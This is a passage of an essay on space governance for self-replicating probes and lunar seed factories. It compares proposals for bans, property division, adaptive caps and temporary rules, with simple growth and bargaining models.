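A probe could harm people or animals far from Earth, where everyone who could enforce these rules lives. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, expects a wave of probes to spread across the galaxy, with both good and bad consequences, and argues that humanity must take responsibility for what they do. This duty would be most demanding if a probe reached an inhabited world. The probe's makers could not apologise for any damage for centuries, let alone repair it, so they would have to decide before launch how the probe should behave.

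A probe could do harm without any hostile purpose. It might contaminate a planet with microbes from Earth, or use up asteroids that a system's inhabitants would need later. Nicholson and Forgan warn that if thousands of probes arrived at an inhabited system at about the same time, the inhabitants might take it for an attack. The probes could avoid this by transmitting their destinations to one another, but those messages would also travel only at the speed of light.

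The law offers little protection. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies but does not define the term. According to Haqq-Misra, the international planetary protection standards that help interpret it have no specific requirements for interstellar missions. He suggests extending an existing proposal for protected parks on Mars to whole planets or planetary systems around other stars. He also notes that a State might be able to keep the discovery of alien technology secret, because the treaty requires it to share results only as far as "feasible and practical".

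The company could program its probe not to copy itself in any system where it found signs of life. This rule would protect a civilisation that used radio much better than it would protect microbes under a kilometre of ice, which the probe could easily miss. If the probe had to be certain that a system was lifeless, it might never copy itself. The company would therefore have to choose an acceptable risk of error before launch, and every later generation of probes would apply that choice at stars nobody had yet examined.

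## Proposals to agree on rules before expansion begins

Whoever launches an interstellar probe has to settle its rules before it leaves. Some researchers think governments should also agree on rules for lunar factories, and whatever might grow out of them, before they start expanding. *Space governance*, Fin Moorhouse's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than five researchers study space governance with the very long term in mind. Their proposals and those of a few lawyers would have quite different effects on the lunar company's seed factory.

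### Stopping or delaying the first factory

The strictest proposals come from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over most research and speeds it up, perhaps fitting a century of new technology into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country with a brief lead could then take so many resources from space that it dominated all the others without attacking them. They suggest preventing this with a ban on owning or using space resources, a requirement for UN approval, or norms that most countries endorse.

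A ban on using space resources would stop the seed factory, which builds machines from lunar soil. A ban only on owning them might not, because the company could dig up the soil and use it without selling anything. If the factory needed UN approval, the outcome would depend on which body decided. Any member of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space could block it, because the committee works by consensus. In the Security Council, China or Russia could veto an American factory and the United States could veto a Chinese or Russian one, so they would probably agree to approve each other's.

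The restrictions could also start later, under an "if... then" agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, as one possible trigger, the space economy growing to 1% of the size of the Earth's. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year, given a world economy of roughly $110 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion, most of it connected with satellites. Rapid growth in satellite internet could therefore trigger a ban on lunar mining before anyone had built a factory on the Moon.

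The trigger could also come far too late, because a factory that only builds more factories has no sales to count. If statisticians valued each copy at $4 billion, which is Metzger and colleagues' estimate for launching a 100-tonne seed, the company's output would pass the threshold in its tenth year, when it had 1,024 factories. If they valued each copy at $40 million, it would pass the threshold in its sixteenth year, when it had 65,536 factories. A better trigger would be the first copy that a system makes from local materials, because there are only two machines at that point and nobody has to estimate their price.

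The other suggested trigger is the start of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse would define this in advance, for example as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. AI companies would know it had begun long before governments did, and they might disagree about how to measure it.

Jordan Stone's proposal is milder. He wants caution and broad participation in the industries that could lead to a solar swarm: asteroid mining, space-based solar power and manufacturing in space, especially with self-replicating machines. He expects a swarm to inherit the rules and habits of those industries. Regulators, investors and engineers could start now without a treaty. Stone does not want to block projects because of abstract concerns, so the lunar company would probably face extra tests and some delay. His call for caution is not yet a rule, so an official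 would still have to decide which tests to require.

### Sharing the ground or the machines

In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse is doubtful about delay because it can require an unrealistic amount of agreement between countries that have commercial and military reasons to go ahead. He sees more promise in settling questions that will matter later, such as how to allocate property.

If governments gave the lunar company a tenth of the 30,000 square kilometres of permanently shadowed ground near the poles, it would fill its share after 11.6 doublings at one factory per square kilometre, compared with 14.9 for the whole area. The division would not slow the company for 11 years, and it would leave land for latecomers.

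Moorhouse thinks that forcing companies to share everything would leave them little reason to go to space, but he is open to rules for very large windfalls. Such a rule could require a company to share machines instead of money. If a company started with one machine, gave other countries a tenth of the copies it built each year, and everyone's machines doubled annually, the company would have about 613 of the 1,024 machines after ten years and the other countries about 411. After 20 years, the other countries would have 64% of the total.

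The drawback is that more countries would be running self-replicating machines, and any of them could remove the copying limits. The recipients would also need the skills to run a lunar factory, which few countries have.

### A cap that changes with experience

In *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025), the American lawyers Wiener and Hamilton propose new institutions for risks that involve more than one celestial body. Their main examples are asteroid impacts, which are mostly natural but could also be caused deliberately, and microbes that spacecraft carry between planets. They do not want to create the institutions immediately or all at once, and they expect the rules to change as people learn more.

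Wiener and Hamilton discuss robotic mining but not robots that copy themselves. They mostly exclude mining that affects only one celestial body, though they note that mining by robots from Earth could count as interplanetary. Mining by the seed factory would then count as interplanetary, but a copy made from lunar soil would raise the same question it raises under the Liability Convention.

Wiener and Hamilton's approach would suit a cap that officials raise as evidence comes in, but the factories could multiply faster than an institution can change its rules. If a rule change takes five years and the number of factories doubles every year, the institution has to start work when there are 32 factories to keep the total from passing 1,024. A rare fault would probably not have appeared by the time that work has to start. Wiener and Hamilton themselves warn against relying on trial and error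 when one error could be catastrophic.

This problem largely disappears if the machines have to stop at the cap until the institution raises it. A slow decision then delays the company while everyone else can still act. The company would complain, with some justification, that officials could end the project by doing nothing.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper about why nobody has found aliens, addresses the machines more directly. In response to the objection that self-replicating probes are too dangerous to build, it argues that a civilisation could prohibit open-ended replication but allow bounded replication, probes that do not replicate, or local manufacturing under strict constraints. Such a rule would allow the lunar factory to go ahead with a limit on replication. The paper's argument is about aliens, and a treaty would need to set a numerical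 limit on the total number of machines, not just on the number of generations.

*Space AI* (2025) suggests an international declaration on AI in space as a stopgap. It also suggests requiring licenses for AI in spacecraft. Licensing the software could work fairly well for self-replicating robots, because a robot made from lunar soil still runs its parent's program.

### Checking compliance

| Proposal | Who has to agree | What starts the rule | How others could check | If China stays out |
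|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or UN approval (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Major space powers, or a UN body | Adoption of the rule, or an agreed trigger | Watching launches and lunar sites | China can build while others wait |
| Property divided in advance (80,000 Hours) | All countries likely to mine | Adoption, before mining | Satellite images of boundaries | China can ignore the boundaries |
| Caution in early industries (Stone) | National regulators and companies | Nothing; it can start now | Licence conditions and company staff | Careful companies may fall behind |
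| Interplanetary institutions (Wiener and Hamilton) | Governments, in stages | New risks and new evidence | Shared monitoring, perhaps using AI | The institution lacks data and authority |

A boundary is the easiest of these rules to check from orbit. The contents of a machine are much harder to check, even on an ordinary mission. When the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in 2019, it spilled an undisclosed sample of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for long periods in a dormant state. International guidelines on contamination already existed, but they relied on national authorities to apply them. The builder of a self-replicating factory could presumably also conceal that it had no copying limit.

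People also break rules they intended to follow. Wiener and Hamilton describe the Apollo 11 quarantine, which NASA set up in case the astronauts brought back dangerous microbes. After the capsule landed in the ocean, the recovery team opened the hatch to get the men out of rough seas and rising heat, which let the air inside escape. A company whose factory had just reached its cap, with customers waiting, might find a similarly good reason for an exception.

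Penalties are a weak deterrent against the worst accidents, because a company may not fear a lawsuit over a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway or destroy the courts. Wiener and Hamilton therefore favour precautions in advance. As one precaution, 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed spacecraft to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, which officials could test on the ground.

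### Countries that stay out

The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) finds that international cooperation in space has declined since the first space race. China and Russia, which have stayed out of the Artemis Accords, are building their own framework for the Moon. An article in The Space Review argues that America's rivals would never consent to a shared framework that respects human freedom. If that is right, a universal ban has little chance, but rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow limit without agreeing about freedom, as the United States and the Soviet Union did several times over nuclear weapons.

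Companies may also reject outside rules. The terms of service for SpaceX's Starlink network state that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. The clause cannot cancel the United States' responsibility for SpaceX under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but it suggests that the company would prefer rules not set by governments on Earth.

A reader commenting on Moorhouse's *Space governance problem profile* thought American law and the Artemis Accords might matter as much as UN agreements. The accords' 19 signatories at the time accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021, or 89%. This is a good reason to start with American rules, which would also cover the lunar company. But one unrestricted seed factory launched by a non-signatory would be enough to start unlimited growth.

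Signatories could protect themselves with a conditional cap, such as agreeing to stop at 64 machines for as long as no outsider had more. If a Chinese system reached 128 and they resumed copying at once, they would stay one doubling behind. Each year spent arguing about whether to resume would put them another doubling behind. They would therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as evidence that an outsider has passed the cap, such as satellite images of its factories.

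### The case for waiting

The 80,000 Hours profile gives several reasons not to rush. People may have better ideas later, so early rules could lock in worse ones. Later decisions may override the early ones, leaving the work with no lasting effect. Very powerful AI will also probably arrive before space is widely settled, and it may change the political order so much that present agreements become irrelevant.

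Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. This is compatible with his call for early agreements if governments agree now to hold back and decide later who gets what.

A temporary rule needs to state clearly what happens when it expires. Suppose the lunar company has 1,024 machines when a ten-year cap ends. If copying may then resume without limit, the company gains by blocking a renewal. If copying instead stays frozen until governments agree on a new rule, the company has a reason to help them agree.

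An early cap that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose. Governments can raise a strict cap after the company has lost a few years, but they may be unable to lower a loose one once the machines exist. Moorhouse cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades matters far less than the risk of settling space badly. That argument works for humanity as a whole, but a country with a rival can accept a strict cap without losing much only if the cap binds both countries. If the machines double every year and only one country obeys the rule, a three-year pause gives the other an eightfold lead.

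Early rules have a mixed record of lasting. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The US Constitution has survived more than a hundredfold growth in population, though Moorhouse admits that most constitutions do not last nearly as long. A lunar factory doubling every year would grow a hundredfold in under seven years. But the limits on seabed nickel production ended before anyone had mined the seabed. Industrial countries had opposed those limits from the start, whereas the main space powers all joined the Outer Space Treaty. An early rule for seed factories would probably last only if the countries able to build them had accepted it.

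### What would outlast the arrival of powerful AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for better AI. They expect AI to help with treaties. For example, two AI negotiators could exchange secrets, reach a deal and then forget everything except the deal. But new institutions may take years to set up, and some chances to agree will have passed by then.

Jordan Stone replies more directly to the suggestion that people should leave space governance to future AI. He points out that AI could become good at building things without making governments any wiser. Officials might distrust its advice, or the law might keep it out of government. He lists three things that would remain from the years before:

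- **Physical access.** Some countries and companies would already control asteroids, fuel depots, launch sites or ground at the lunar poles.
- **Institutions.** Governments with AI advisers would inherit whatever arrangements for cooperation existed at the time.
- **Military positions.** Early sensors and interceptors in space would be hard to remove.

The argument about physical access is the most convincing. If the lunar company has 1,024 factories near the south pole when the AI arrives, the factories will remain there, and someone would have to persuade the company to share the ground, pay it or force it. The argument about institutions is less certain, because an upheaval large enough to change everything else could replace them too. If institutions do last, that can also be a reason to wait, since bad ones would last as long as good ones.

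Stone's reply is therefore a better argument for setting early limits on occupying ground than for working out a complete property system now. The limits could be crude, such as a maximum number of machines near each pole.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse think rivals may agree more easily while none of them knows who will win the race, because a country would usually prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them. After the race, the winner has no reason to offer the others a share.

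A simple model shows how the room for agreement shrinks. Suppose that each side values a share s of the resources at √s, so that the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. If the United States has a chance p of winning everything, it will accept any guaranteed share above p². China will accept any share above (1 − p)². What remains for them to bargain over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

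| Chance that the United States wins | Smallest share it would accept | Smallest share China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The result depends on how countries value resources. If both sides always value twice the resources twice as much, each will demand a share equal to its chance of winning, and neither will gain from a deal. A government that cared mainly about being ahead of its rival would be even harder to satisfy. The United States is the favourite because it already launches most of the world's mass to orbit, but nobody knows which country will have the first working seed factory.

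Governments may find it easier to agree about other stars than about the Moon. Moorhouse argues in the profile for 80,000 Hours that countries care little about gains they may not survive to enjoy, so they can be generous about the distant future, though he is not sure this happens in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring a high degree of international consensus for any mission beyond the solar system, and think governments might not object. The requirement would not affect the lunar factory until the company wanted to launch an interstellar probe. Governments will bargain much harder over lunar ice because it could be valuable within ten years.

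The winner might also break any early deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems could one day enforce treaties in a way both sides can verify. Until then, a promise to share machines every year would be safer than one to share the winnings at the end. If the lunar company stopped its deliveries after ten years, the other countries would notice within a year, and they would already have about 411 machines.
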